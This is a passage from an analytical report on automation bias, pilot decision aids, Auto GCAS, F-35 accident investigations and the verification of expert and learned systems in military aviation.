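In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared two ways of helping pilots deal with ice. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so an instruction that is right for one can be disastrous for the other. For a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while for a tail stall the pilot generally pulls back and retracts the flaps.

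Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed which control actions to take. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid. Performance suffered more with the command display, particularly when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot whose status display shows ice on the tail still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft is not behaving as if its tail were iced.

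In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight helicopter pilots fly around bad weather in a simulator with three different map displays. The first was a plain map, the second suggested a single route, and the third showed the range of workable routes and left the choice to the pilot. For the last two, the computer tested 20,301 possible turning points for each leg but considered only routes with at most one turn.

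On the second leg of each flight, the researchers gave the pilots situations outside those limits. Either the shortest route needed two turns and ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather, or a new area appeared that the computer did not recognise.

| Best route chosen, out of 8 | Plain map | Suggested route | Range of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two weather areas | 8 | 2 | 7 |
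| Weather the computer did not recognise | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The difference was significant for the gap but not for the unrecognised weather. The pilots knew what the computer could and could not do, but its suggestion apparently stopped most of them from looking for the gap, which all eight found with the plain map.

The suggested route may also have affected pilots' judgement of fuel. When the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots with the suggested route thought they could finish the leg but ran out of fuel. Nobody with the plain map made that mistake. The researchers left one pilot out of this comparison because of problems with the controls. These numbers are too small to be conclusive. The pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness showed no sign of a problem, and their NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly between displays.

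The pilots liked the suggested route best even in weather the aid did not recognise, when they could see that the advice was wrong. Acceptance by pilots is therefore poor evidence that an aid is safe, and the high marks that crews gave CAMA and the helicopter associate do not show that either was safe.

### More automation, better routine results and worse failures

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing automation. They counted a machine that chooses an action as more automated than one that only analyses information, and one that acts without asking as more automated still. Greater automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, lowered workload. It also worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. These declines were most likely when automation went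 beyond analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the difference between a status display and a command display.

Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose pilots respond correctly 95 per cent of the time with a working status display and 97 per cent with a working command display. When the aid is wrong, these fall to 80 and 50 per cent. If the aid is wrong in a fraction f of cases, the command display is better when

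(1 − f) × 2 > f × 30,

which means when it is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time. If a mistake during a failure costs ten times as much as a routine mistake, the limit drops to about 0.7 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why one air force could reasonably choose orders for a simple, well-tested function and another could choose status for tactics.

### Five false alerts in six

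Most of these experiments concern people who rely on an aid too much. People can also rely too little on an aid that monitors for rare threats, even if its sensors are good.

A hypothetical warning system checks for a threat at regular intervals. A threat is present in 1 per cent of them. The system detects 95 per cent of threats and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the intervals with no threat. Over 10,000 intervals, the results would be as follows.

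| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No threat | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, or about 16 per cent. False alarms outnumber true alerts because there are 99 times as many intervals without a threat as with one, which is known as the base-rate problem. If threats were present in 20 per cent of the intervals, as they might be over a heavily defended target, about 83 per cent of the same system's alerts would be true.

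If each interval lasts a minute, the pilot gets an alert about every 17 minutes and a true one less than once in 100 minutes. People tend to ignore or switch off alarms that are so often false. A pilot who learns to doubt the alerts on quiet patrols, where doubt is justified, may also doubt them on the one mission when most are real. But the system's silence is very informative, since a threat is present in only about one silent interval in 1,900. A pilot who stops listening to the system altogether loses that information too.

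If designers made the system stricter, it might detect 80 per cent of threats and give false alarms in only 0.5 per cent of the other intervals. About 62 per cent of its alerts would then be true, but it would miss 20 threats in 100 instead of five. Which setting is better depends on who responds. If the aircraft releases decoys automatically, the sensitive setting protects it against 95 threats in 100 and the strict one against 80. If the pilot has to respond, and answers only half of the alerts from the sensitive system but nine in ten from the strict one, the numbers become about 48 and 72, so the strict setting is better.

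Combining two sensors can raise the proportion of true alerts without missing as many threats. If two systems like the original make their mistakes independently, and the pilot hears an alert only when both detect a threat, about 78 per cent of alerts are true and the pair detects 90 per cent of threats.

The aid in Skitka's experiment gave the students correct instructions 94 per cent of the time, so following it was usually the right choice. Pilots who get five false alerts for every true one learn to ignore them. Combat crews could have both problems at once, ignoring the missile warning while accepting whatever route the planner proposes.

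### From students and airline pilots to combat crews

None of these experiments tested combat crews under threat. The airline pilots in the flight-planning study came closest to a military group, with an average of 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying experience. With only ten pilots per design, they could easily have missed one, but nothing suggests that military flying experience helped.

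Combat crews might be expected to do better than students because they have far more training and, according to McDaniel, had learned to distrust avionics and check it constantly. Their lives also depend on the result, whereas a student who presses the wrong button in a laboratory loses nothing. However, Skitka reports that a related simulator study also found automation bias in crews of professional pilots.

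Lack of time, however, would probably make a pilot in a 20-second fight rely more heavily on the advice. The airline pilots had roughly an hour and a half for four flights, including the debriefing, and some still accepted a route that they later condemned. The effect of time pressure is an inference, because the experiments did not vary the time available from hours to seconds.

The 12 events on which Skitka's aid failed were no more important than the rest. In combat, an enemy who discovers what an aid misses will exploit it. The failure rate (f in the calculation above) could then be much higher than in testing, and the failures would come when they did the most harm.

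Learned aids such as Centaur may make the problem harder. Friesen's pilots could state their computer's limits in one sentence but still overlooked routes outside them. The limits of a program that learned from simulated battles are much harder to describe. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy paper, calls automation bias a significant challenge for using AI in military operations. The experiments support that concern, but they do not provide an error rate that an air force could apply to its own crews.

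### Remedies for over-reliance

Showing status instead of giving commands has the best support of the proposed display changes. Status displays did less harm than commands in the icing experiment, and Friesen's display of possible routes avoided most of the damage that a single suggestion caused. Both experiments were small. Status also takes longer to use because the pilot has to work out the action, so it is better suited to choosing a route than to responding to a missile six seconds away.

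Aircrew representatives asked for something similar at a 1994 workshop whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published. They said that aids should offer information relevant to aircrew's own criteria for a decision, and that they did not want to become "tag along button pushers". But Friesen's pilots preferred the display that chose for them, so if an air force lets pilots select their own settings, they may give up the protection.

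The evidence for showing reasons is much weaker, because none of these experiments compared the same recommendation with and without an explanation. In the flight-planning study, an explanation might not have helped. The computer chose the poor route because the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along it. An explanation giving that reason would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the possibility that the forecast was wrong, which the program did not take into account. A list of reasons is most useful when one of the reasons is wrong, for example because of a faulty sensor reading, and least useful when the designers left something out.

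Delaying the advice is a plausible response to Smith's finding about early recommendations. The flight-planning study tested this only indirectly, by comparing a route that pilots had to request with one that appeared at once. Three pilots out of ten accepted the poor route when they had to request it and four when it appeared at once, which is no real difference. However, pilots could request a route as soon as they saw the problem, and some did, so their advice was not delayed. A proper test would make pilots commit to their own plan before seeing the computer's. Layton and colleagues suggested instead that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's choices and overlook a better one.

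Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did training people that they must verify. Having a co-pilot did not help either, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It did not help them notice events that the aid failed to report, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least prompts a person to look at the gauges.

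Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the finding does not show that a commander could get the same result by imposing accountability.

The most promising remedy for complacency is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the effect of doing so as empirically well understood, and it fits the finding that people monitor a machine better when its performance varies. In a cockpit, a pilot could take over route planning for ten minutes on the way to the target. The timing would need care, because returning the task during an attack would add to the workload the aid was meant to reduce.

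## Service records and accident investigations

Air forces know little about how expert systems behave in squadron service because so few entered it. They have much better records of automation that took over other parts of the pilot's job, such as pulling out of a dive, merging sensor reports or moving the control surfaces. Most of this automation is conventional software that applies equations and fixed limits. It has no knowledge base of specialists' rules and cannot show the pilot a chain of reasoning.

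These records still help in judging expert systems, because a wrong input is as harmful to an equation as to an if-then rule, and the pilot has the same few seconds to notice the error. They are less useful for judging tactical advice. It is clear after an automatic pull-up whether the aircraft missed the ground, but a recommended route may have been bad even if the aircraft returned safely.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

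The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint under high g-forces, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the Air Force's research laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014. It works roughly like this:

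1. The computer uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the jet's path, including the path of an emergency pull-up.
2. It compares the prediction with a digital map of the terrain.
3. As long as a later pull-up would still clear the ground, it does nothing.
4. At the last safe moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

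The pilot can override the manoeuvre but does not have to do anything to start it, so it works even if the pilot is unconscious.

The last safe moment depends mainly on speed. The height lost in a pull-up is roughly

v² × (1 − cos θ) ÷ ((n − 1) × 9.8),

where v is the speed in metres a second, θ is the angle of the dive and n is the strength of the pull in g. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 480 knots loses about 455 metres in a 5g pull. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it falls another 175 metres, so the computer has to act about 630 metres above the ground. At 652 knots the pull alone takes about 840 metres.

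By waiting until the last moment to act, the computer can be nearly certain that the pilot needs help without estimating the pilot's intentions. Much more sophisticated systems failed to solve the problem of telling when a pilot needs help. Most pilots in a steep dive still intend to be there ten seconds before impact, but hardly any do at the last moment. Acting even slightly early can also disrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. A pilot practising a dive attack might plan to pull out at 700 metres, and the computer would ruin the attack if it acted a second earlier than it had to, at about 805 metres.

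By the same logic, the developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Collision prevention came last because pilots could switch the system off. If it had taken control during ordinary attacks, they would soon have done so and lost its protection.

Auto GCAS is near the top of McDaniel's scale of automation because it acts without waiting for the pilot's approval. McDaniel thought such levels suited highly reliable functions, and the test results were encouraging. Air Combat Command reports that by autumn 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560, and this limit applies only if the test dives resembled real ones.

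In May 2016 Auto GCAS saved a foreign student pilot who fainted during a training manoeuvre in an F-16. According to Fighter Sweep, the jet could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. The pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up and added his own control input. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that in August he met the squadron that had tested the system.

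No decision aid would have helped this pilot, however good its advice. Fighter Sweep's writer also interviewed F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked Auto GCAS. Pilots in the laboratory experiments liked displays that misled them, so the F-16 pilots' approval is weak evidence that Auto GCAS works, though it is better evidence that pilots will leave it on.

### How many it has saved, and what it misses

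Published counts of the pilots and aircraft saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, and its later *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet had two people aboard. None of the three counts is recent. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded but gives no new total.

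The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this kind. Combined with the 75 per cent figure, that would eliminate nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. However, the 98 per cent figure is an estimate of what the system can do, and the counts of saves come without matching counts of failures or unnecessary pull-ups.

Some of the gaps in Auto GCAS's protection follow from its design. Its terrain map may not include a new mast or a power line. The system cannot save an aircraft that has stopped responding to its controls, or one that is already too low and slow to climb. It also must not intervene during landing, when every normal flight path leads to the ground.

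Pilots have died in aircraft that lacked an automatic ground collision avoidance system. A 2001 crash killed one of the test squadron's pilots and a photographer. Air Force Reserve Command quotes the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, as saying that an automatic pull-up could have saved them. In April 2019 Japan lost an F-35A and its pilot over the Pacific, probably because the pilot was disoriented. Lockheed Martin planned to begin fitting F-35s with their version of the system that June.

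Other forces have since decided to buy such protection. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will put it on Super Hornets and Growlers. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over when its F-16s are about to crash.

### One target, two tracks: sensor fusion on the F-35

Auto GCAS only has to predict collisions with the ground. The F-35's fusion software has a harder task because it tracks targets that move and try to avoid detection. It combines reports from the radar, infrared cameras, receivers that pick up enemy radar, and other aircraft, and is designed to show the pilot one track for each real object. Pilots of older fighters do this themselves by comparing displays.

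The central step is deciding whether two reports describe the same thing. Suppose that two F-35s each measure an enemy's position with a typical error of 200 metres, and that their reports are 600 metres apart. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

√(200² + 200²) ≈ 283 metres.

No distance limit for merging sensor reports can avoid both showing one aircraft as two and showing two as one. In an invented example, two jets report the same enemy fighter at positions 600 metres apart. A designer might merge any reports less than about 850 metres apart, so the pilot sees one track. If one jet's sensor is slightly out of line and shifts its report by another 500 metres, the gap grows to 1,100 metres and the pilot sees two enemies. Widening the limit to 1,200 metres removes the duplicate, but it would also make two real fighters flying a kilometre apart appear as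 one.

Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who then ran the F-35 programme, explained in 2015 that several jets looking at one threat from different angles would see it slightly differently, and the F-35's fusion software could not tell whether there was one threat or more. The Pentagon's operational test office, in its annual report for the 2014 fiscal year, had already called the fusion of data from the jet's own sensors and from outside sources deficient. It found high rates of false alarms and false tracks from the infrared cameras, even with later versions of the software.

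Duplicate tracks create some of the work that fusion was supposed to remove. If four enemy aircraft appear as six symbols and the pilot needs five seconds to check each one, checking takes 30 seconds. In the hypothetical encounter with a closing fighter, that was all the time the pilot had for everything except flying. A pilot who stops checking has less to do but may fire at an aircraft that isn't there, or count two enemies when there are four.

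Several versions of the software have followed, so the 2014 finding is poor evidence of how often pilots see a false track today. The newer software has also had problems. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s with upgraded computers in July 2023 because the software was not ready, and resumed a year later with a version suitable only for training. The test office's report for the 2024 fiscal year found that the programme had not become any better at delivering software fixes and new capabilities on schedule. That finding covers the whole aircraft, not just fusion.

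### Hill, 2022: corrections that added up

A pilot who is shown a false track can still fly the aircraft. On 19 October 2022, however, an F-35A near Hill Air Force Base in Utah had false data about its own motion, and the pilot lost control seconds before landing. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) gives the fullest account.

In an F-35, a computer uses the pilot's stick movements and a model of the aircraft to work out which control surfaces to move and how far. The correct movements depend on the airspeed, the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) and how far the jet is flying sideways (the sideslip). Software calculates these values from air pressures measured through probes and flush ports on both sides of the aircraft.

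The jet was the third of four to land, and it flew into the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:08:18 | The pilot switched on automatic throttle for the landing. |
| 18:08:27 | The jet entered the wake. |
| 18:08:29 | A caution appeared and sounded: air data degraded. |
| 18:08:30 | The jet left the wake. The pilot selected full afterburner to abandon the landing. |
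| 18:08:33 | The jet banked sharply to the left. |
| 18:08:34 | It departed from controlled flight. |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejected at about 200 feet. |

The disturbed air pushed the left probe's readings outside their limits, so the software excluded them. The right probe's readings then went in and out of limits several times in three seconds. Each time, the software switched between its main sources and a backup.

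The two sources never match exactly, and a sudden jump between them would jerk the control surfaces. To smooth the change, the software added a correction that faded over about four seconds. This works for a single switch, but at Hill the switches came so quickly that the software added each new correction to what remained of the earlier ones.

Suppose that each switch adds a correction of 10 degrees, which then fades evenly. Two seconds after a single switch, 5 degrees are left. With five switches at half-second intervals, the total at the moment of the fifth is

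5 + 6.25 + 7.5 + 8.75 + 10 = 37.5 degrees.

The computed angle of attack ended up more than 40 degrees away from the true one, so the software moved the control surfaces correctly for a flight condition the jet was not in. A test pilot watching from the ground saw the tail and flaps making huge, rapid movements and estimated that the jet was flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways, compared with a normal limit of 8 degrees during an approach.

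The pilot responded to the caution within about a second, but the response made no difference. When investigators put a simulator into a similar state, every attempt ended in loss of control with no apparent warning. The harder the pilots tried to keep control, the more violently the simulator departed from controlled flight. In McDaniel's terms, there was no lower level of automation to step down to, because a person cannot fly an F-35 without the computer.

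The caution identified bad data but did not show how the data was affecting the controls. In *The Next Step Toward Autopilot in Combat*, Tucker quotes the aviation researcher Shawn Pruchnicki on automation that is "powerful, strong and silent". Pruchnicki's example was an Air Transat airliner that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to a landing. Its fuel system had moved fuel towards a leak and given the crew only a subtle message. The crew had also opened a valve that fed the leaking side, so the lack of a clear warning was not the only cause.

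The people at Hill had one chance to prevent the crash. In that evening's light winds, local rules required 9,000 feet between landing aircraft, but the pilot was 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind the jet in front. A wingman had heard the announcement that wake procedures were in force but did not pass it on. The board named the spacing as a contributing factor, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC Releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-35A Crash in Utah* (2023).

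The spacing rule existed to protect pilots from a sudden roll near the ground, and nobody had connected it with air data. The sensors and flight controls had all worked as designed. F-35 pilots regularly fly through wakes, and this was the first known case in more than 600,000 flight hours of a wake disrupting the air data system. A 10,000-hour test programme has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 600,000 hours.

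### Eglin, 2020: a speed the pilot had set

The automatic throttle at Hill adjusted power to keep the right conditions for landing. The F-35 also has a simpler mode, speed hold, which keeps the speed the pilot has selected. On the night of 19 May 2020, an F-35A pilot landed at 202 knots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with speed hold still on.

That was about 50 knots too fast, and it gave the jet roughly three-quarters more energy than at the proper speed. The automation had no incorrect information at this stage. It held the speed it had been given and was not designed to check whether that speed suited the runway ahead.

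The jet bounced and began to pitch up and down. The pilot tried to correct the movement, then selected full afterburner and pulled back on the stick to take off again. The tail surfaces did not respond as intended, and the nose stayed down. The pilot ejected and survived.

The Air Force's accident board blamed both the landing speed and the conflict between the pilot's commands and the movement of the tail. It also found that a misaligned helmet display had distracted the pilot, that fatigue had impaired his thinking, and that he knew too little about the flight-control logic. The simulator could not have taught him how the jet behaves after bouncing on landing, because it did not reproduce that behavior.

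This accident is harder to classify than Hill. Until touchdown, the pilot could have prevented it by checking his speed and switching off speed hold. An engineer might call that pilot error, since the mode worked as designed. Bainbridge would probably have noticed that the automation had relieved the pilot of adjusting the throttle, a small task that would otherwise have kept him aware of his speed. Once the jet had bounced, he had very little time to react and was wrong about what the controls would do.

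### Eielson, 2025: in the air with ground controls

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska with water in the hydraulic fluid of its landing gear. The water froze, and the nose wheel jammed about 17 degrees to the left. The pilot stayed in the air and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with Lockheed Martin engineers. They tried to straighten the wheel with two touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again.

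Neither attempt worked, and ice now kept the main landing gear from extending fully as well. After the second attempt, the weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground, so the flight controls switched to ground mode while it was still flying. The jet became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

The sensors may have been working correctly. They detect whether the landing-gear legs are compressed, and ice was holding the legs in. The mistake was to infer from the compressed legs that the aircraft had landed. In the invented generator example, a broken wire similarly made a good rule give bad advice.

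Extra sensors gave little protection because one batch of contaminated fluid can freeze in every landing-gear leg on the same cold day. If three sensors each gave a wrong reading once in 1,000 flights, independently of one another, all three would be wrong together once in a billion flights. When the failures share a cause, the risk may be closer to that of a single sensor failing.

A cross-check would need careful design. It could rely on the fact that no aircraft on the ground is climbing at flying speed. But at Hill the air data went wrong, and a check that used it could make the opposite mistake and leave a landed jet in flight mode. Designers would have to decide in advance which source to trust when two conflict.

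Once the controls changed mode, the pilot could only eject, so any decision that could have helped had to come earlier. Lockheed Martin had warned in April 2024 that these sensors could cause problems in extreme cold and make the jet hard to control. The board thought that if the people on the call had consulted this guidance, they would probably have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. It also criticised how the base had handled and serviced the hydraulic fluid. Another F-35 at Eielson had similar icing nine days later and landed safely.

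Of the three accidents, Eielson least resembles a 20-second fight, because the pilot had most of an hour and a team of experts to help. They still missed the critical fact. More time lets people question the automation only if they know which assumption to check.

### Threat warnings in three seconds

Nobody ejected because of bad advice in these accidents. Much less is recorded about aids that inform crews in combat. One striking recent claim concerns Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on 12 May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the previous 60 days (Seck 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

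The tool takes top-secret intelligence about threats, converts it to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and to the ground stations from which crews fly Reaper drones. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to do this. Conley said it now took two to three seconds.

The tool delivers warnings faster. It shows aircrew where the danger is, but Conley described no recommended route or manoeuvre. The speed matters a great deal because an aircraft at 480 knots flies at least 160 nautical miles in the 20 minutes that the old process took, and less than half a mile in the three seconds that the new one takes. Under the old process, a warning about a mobile missile launcher could easily have been useless by the time it arrived.

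The claim about saved aircraft is harder to accept. Conley said data supported it but gave no number or method. Suppose 100 crews receive a warning, change course and return safely. If the enemy would otherwise have hit only one of them, the tool saved one aircraft, although all 100 crews might reasonably believe it saved theirs. Seck notes that hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10, but these losses do not show how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

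Conley also said that people were now "on the loop" and no longer part of the process the whole time. This makes the process fast, but if the tool gives the wrong position for a missile site, the error may also reach the cockpit in three seconds, without anyone having looked at it.

### Why saves are easier to count than harms

Auto GCAS produces unusually good evidence of its saves. The computer takes control at a definite moment, and both the pilot and the cockpit recording survive. Because the system waits so long to intervene, it is hard to argue that the pilot would have recovered anyway. Most decision aids produce no such evidence, since a flight on which a route planner kept the crew away from a missile looks like any other uneventful flight.

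Accidents involving automation can also be classified under other causes. Hill can be described as an automation accident or a failure to keep proper spacing, Eglin as a flight-control problem or a pilot landing too fast, and Eielson as a sensor problem or water in the hydraulic fluid. Each description is correct, so a list of losses due to automation could include all three or, under a strict enough definition, only Hill.

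Accident boards do not investigate smaller harms, such as when a pilot spends ten seconds on a duplicate track and notices something else late, or when automation bias leads a crew to accept a poor route that happens to be undefended. The pilots themselves may not know that it happened. When skills fade over several years, there is no specific date on which they were lost.

Publicity also emphasises the saves. Lockheed Martin projects that Auto GCAS and its air-to-air counterpart will save 34 aircraft, 25 pilots and $2.3 billion over 15 years. Air Combat Command describes an analysis in which each dollar spent on Auto GCAS preserved $65 worth of aircraft. Neither figure deducts losses from accidents in which automation played a part, though both may well be right, since the ground-collision problem was large and the solution is narrow and well tested.

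Comparing the total loss rate before and after an air force introduces an aid would capture harms as well as saves, however anyone classified them. But fighters crash too rarely for this to work quickly. Suppose a fleet loses ten aircraft in the million flight hours before it gets an aid and six in the next million. Even if the aid did nothing, chance would produce a fall at least that large about 23% of the time. Over ten million hours before and ten million after, the same rates would mean 100 losses and 60, and the improvement would be hard to dispute. The whole F-35 fleet had flown a little over 600,000 hours when investigators looked into the crash at Hill.

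## Certification, testing and responsibility

An air force has to decide whether an aid is fit to fly before the aid has a service record. Two leaders of the Pilot's Associate programme wrote in 1991, in a passage that the Good Science Project quotes, that the lack of good ways to verify such a system was becoming a problem. That year, Edward Gliatti of Wright Laboratory wrote in his evaluation of the AGARD symposium on machine intelligence that verification and validation had to improve across the field before developers could prove that the technology worked and sell it to users.

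Lockheed's team tested the associate thoroughly. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) lists computer-only combat simulations, tests of separate software units, tests of real-time speed and trials with pilots. Such tests find faults, but the team also needed to know when it had tested enough.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the real task. A program that applied the four invented generator rules perfectly would pass verification but fail validation, because a broken sensor wire would make it tell the pilot of a healthy aircraft to land.

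### More situations than anyone can test

Suppose an aid has 30 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the generator is working and whether a radar has locked on to the aircraft. The number of possible combinations is

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

A computer running 1,000 tests a second would take about 12 days to test every combination of 30 on/off inputs. With 40 inputs, it would take 35 years. NASA's flight status monitor received 96 signals, which had about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations if each signal was either on or off.

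Somebody also has to know the right answer to each test, which is harder than running it. An expert who spent a minute on each of the billion combinations would need about 2,000 years.

Real inputs are harder to test, since many are continuous measurements and their order can matter. In the F-35 crash at Hill, the error built up over several seconds, so no test of a single instant would have revealed it. Harrison and Harrison (1994), in *Validating an embedded intelligent sensor control system*, concluded that comprehensive testing of a knowledge-based part in a real-time control system is often impossible.

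Engineers can reduce the number of combinations to test by dividing the program. If the 30 inputs fall into six unrelated groups of five, each group has 32 combinations and the total is 192. This works only if the groups are unrelated, which they seldom are in an associate. For example, fuel limits the route, the route determines which missile sites matter, and evading a missile burns fuel.

In *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Duke (1988) thought that testing the parts of a knowledge-based system separately was difficult if not impossible. Duke uses a deliberately easy example, ten rules that hold an F-15 at a chosen altitude. One rule moves the stick forward if the aircraft is accelerating upwards too fast. Checking that the rules take over safely from different starting conditions requires at least eight tests at each combination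 of altitude and speed.

A full autopilot would control three axes, and Duke assumed that engineers would have to test every combination of the three. With eight tests for each axis, that makes 512 tests. Repeating them at 20 combinations of altitude and speed would take 10,240 tests, none of which includes an equipment failure. A conventional autopilot needs fewer tests because engineers have mathematical models of how it behaves between the test points.

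The alternative to testing everything is to fly a sample of missions and count the failures. If an aid fails in exactly 1 mission in 1,000, the chance that it gets through n missions without failing is 0.999ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

An air force needs about 3,000 missions without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. At one mission a day, that takes more than eight years. If the test plan allows for one failure, the number rises to about 4,700.

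No associate system was flown nearly enough to demonstrate high reliability. The four crews at Mesa made about 36 flights with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Even if it had never failed, that many flights would have shown only that it failed in fewer than about 8 per cent of missions.

Simulators can run 3,000 missions quickly, but the results apply to simulated weather, sensors and enemies rather than real ones. Each change to the software also weakens the earlier evidence. Engineers may argue that a small change leaves most of the old results valid, and that argument is easier to make if they can read the program and see what the change affects.

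### Written rules and trained networks

An expert system has an advantage here because a pilot can read a rule and say that it is wrong, and other programs can check the whole set. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues describe one that Lockheed was developing to check knowledge bases for correctness, consistency and completeness. In the generator example, a tool of this kind might find a second rule that told the pilot to leave all the equipment on, or find that no rule covered a failed battery. It would not find the broken wire, because the four rules do not contradict one another and none of them mentions a wire.

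Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* separates tests with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the rules are consistent, from tests whose results somebody has to interpret. If a test shows that an aid gives good advice in 94 cases out of 100, somebody still has to decide whether 94 is enough.

Duke thought developers had made the problem look worse than it was. Most knowledge-based systems in 1988 did not learn, and Duke considered them complex but not unpredictable. Duke thought the biggest obstacle might be the systems' advocates, who put off the people who had to approve them by stressing how different the systems were from ordinary software. Duke's standard was that a critical system must never give a wrong answer, though it need not find the best one.

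An autopilot can meet that standard, because everyone agrees on what holding an altitude means. Tactical advice is harder to judge. A turn away from one missile site may expose the aircraft to another, and two experienced pilots may disagree about whether the turn was a mistake. Duke proposed starting with well-understood tasks and extending the programs and the test methods together. This makes sense, but it postpones help with tactics, which is where pilots most wanted it.

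Learned systems have some of these difficulties and add others. The table compares a set of written rules with a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training.

| | Written rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A pilot can read a rule and object to it. | Engineers can read every number, but a single number rarely means anything to a pilot. |
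| Tracing | A log lists the rules that led to the advice. | A log allows engineers to repeat the calculation, but it does not give a reason that a pilot could check. |
| Testing | Tools find contradictions and some gaps. Simulations and flights have to find the rest. | Engineers rely mainly on simulations and flights. |
| Changing | An engineer edits one rule, which may disturb others. | Retraining may change the behaviour in situations that nobody meant to alter. |

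The difference between an expert system and a neural network narrows as the rule base grows, since nobody can keep several thousand interacting rules in mind. A network is also less erratic than people sometimes suppose, because it normally gives the same output for the same input if engineers stop its training before the flight. An agent that learns by fighting simulated battles may also run into failures that no engineer would have thought to test.

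### Limits, fallbacks and safety pilots

Engineers who cannot prove that a program is correct try to prove that its errors will do little harm. NASA's Dryden centre, where Duke worked, sorted flight systems into three levels. Level A systems could cause the loss of an aircraft or a life, level B systems the loss of a mission, and level C systems only inaccurate results or wasted resources. Engineers could test a level C system without a pilot or a real-time simulation, but level A tests generally required real flight hardware connected to the simulator.

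Engineers have less to prove when a program has less authority. A route planner that only draws a line on a map seems to fall under level B or C. That rating assumes the pilot will catch the planner's errors, a risky assumption given the laboratory experiments on automation bias.

A fallback is a simple program that runs beside the complicated one and that engineers can check thoroughly. It monitors a few limits and takes over before the aircraft crosses them. Suppose a learned agent must stay above 5,000 feet and recovering from its steepest dive takes 1,500 feet. The fallback takes control at 6,500 feet in such a dive, whatever the agent is commanding. Engineers must prove that the fallback measures height correctly and that the recovery works, but they don't have to understand the agent. Auto GCAS does much the same for a human pilot.

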